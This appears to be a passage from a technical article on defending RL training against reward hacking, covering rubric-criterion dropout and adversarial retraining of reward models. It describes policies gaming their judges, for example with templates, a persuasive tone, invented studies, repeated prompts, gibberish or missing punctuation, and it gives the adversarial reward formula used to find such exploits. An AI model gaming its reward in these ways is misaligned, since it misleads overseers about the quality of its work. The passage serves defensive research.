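Dropout barely changed the peak scores and mainly slowed the later decline. With half the criteria ignored, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The smaller gains may also be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. They repeated one medical setting, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria ignored. The policy scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

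Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and ignored whole groups. In their reported comparisons, this raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, no more than the difference between the two repeated runs.

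Dropout makes the reward for exploiting any one criterion less predictable, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. A trick's average advantage over other answers stays the same, apart from a scaling factor that GRPO largely removes. Suppose each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being ignored. A template that gains 10 points on one criterion and a confident tone that gains one point on each of ten criteria would both earn 5 points on average, but the standard deviation would be 5 for the template and only about 1.6 for the tone. Dropout is therefore least effective against habits that improve many verdicts at once, as a persuasive tone or a convincing fabrication might.

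The method is cheap on tasks without answer keys, but a developer still has to choose what share of the criteria to ignore. In medicine, ignoring 60% of them gave a slightly lower score than ignoring none. The researchers needed the reference judge to find this out. It cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, although they used it only at intervals. An error shared by both judges would also distort the developer's choice.

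### Retraining the judge on its failures

Changing the rubric leaves the judge as it is, so another option is to find what fools the judge and train it to reject that. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with the reward models used in RLHF. They trained an adversarial policy to write answers that one reward model, the target, scored highly and a second scored poorly. As long as the target's score for an answer was above a threshold, the adversarial policy's reward was

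target's score − λ × second model's score,

where λ was between 8 and 12 and the researchers put the two models' scores on a common scale.

The policy found failures in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human evaluators confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on each model. Few attacks worked on more than one model, so a varied panel might have caught many of them.

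Bukharin and colleagues then took about 1,000 of the bad answers, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as better, added these pairs to the training data, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the adversarial policy could no longer find successful attacks. In ordinary training against the new reward models, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was again stability.

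This method is designed to find errors that one reward model makes and the other doesn't. Suppose λ is 10 and an average answer scores 0 with both models. Gibberish that scores 2 with the target and −2 with the second model earns the adversarial policy 2 + 20 = 22. An invented study that scores 2 with both earns 2 − 20 = −18, so the policy learns to avoid fabrications that both models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss answers that every reward model overrates.

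The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training, but required no human labels for the new pairs. The researchers could assume that an ordinary answer was better than one the second model scored so badly. That assumption would be less safe for a fluent answer with a false citation, particularly if the ordinary answer also contained errors. An expert or a judge with access to the sources would have to label such cases, just as someone has to supply the answers when a method uses known answers on a few prompts. A developer would also need a judge whose parameters they can change, which rules out many of the strongest commercial models.
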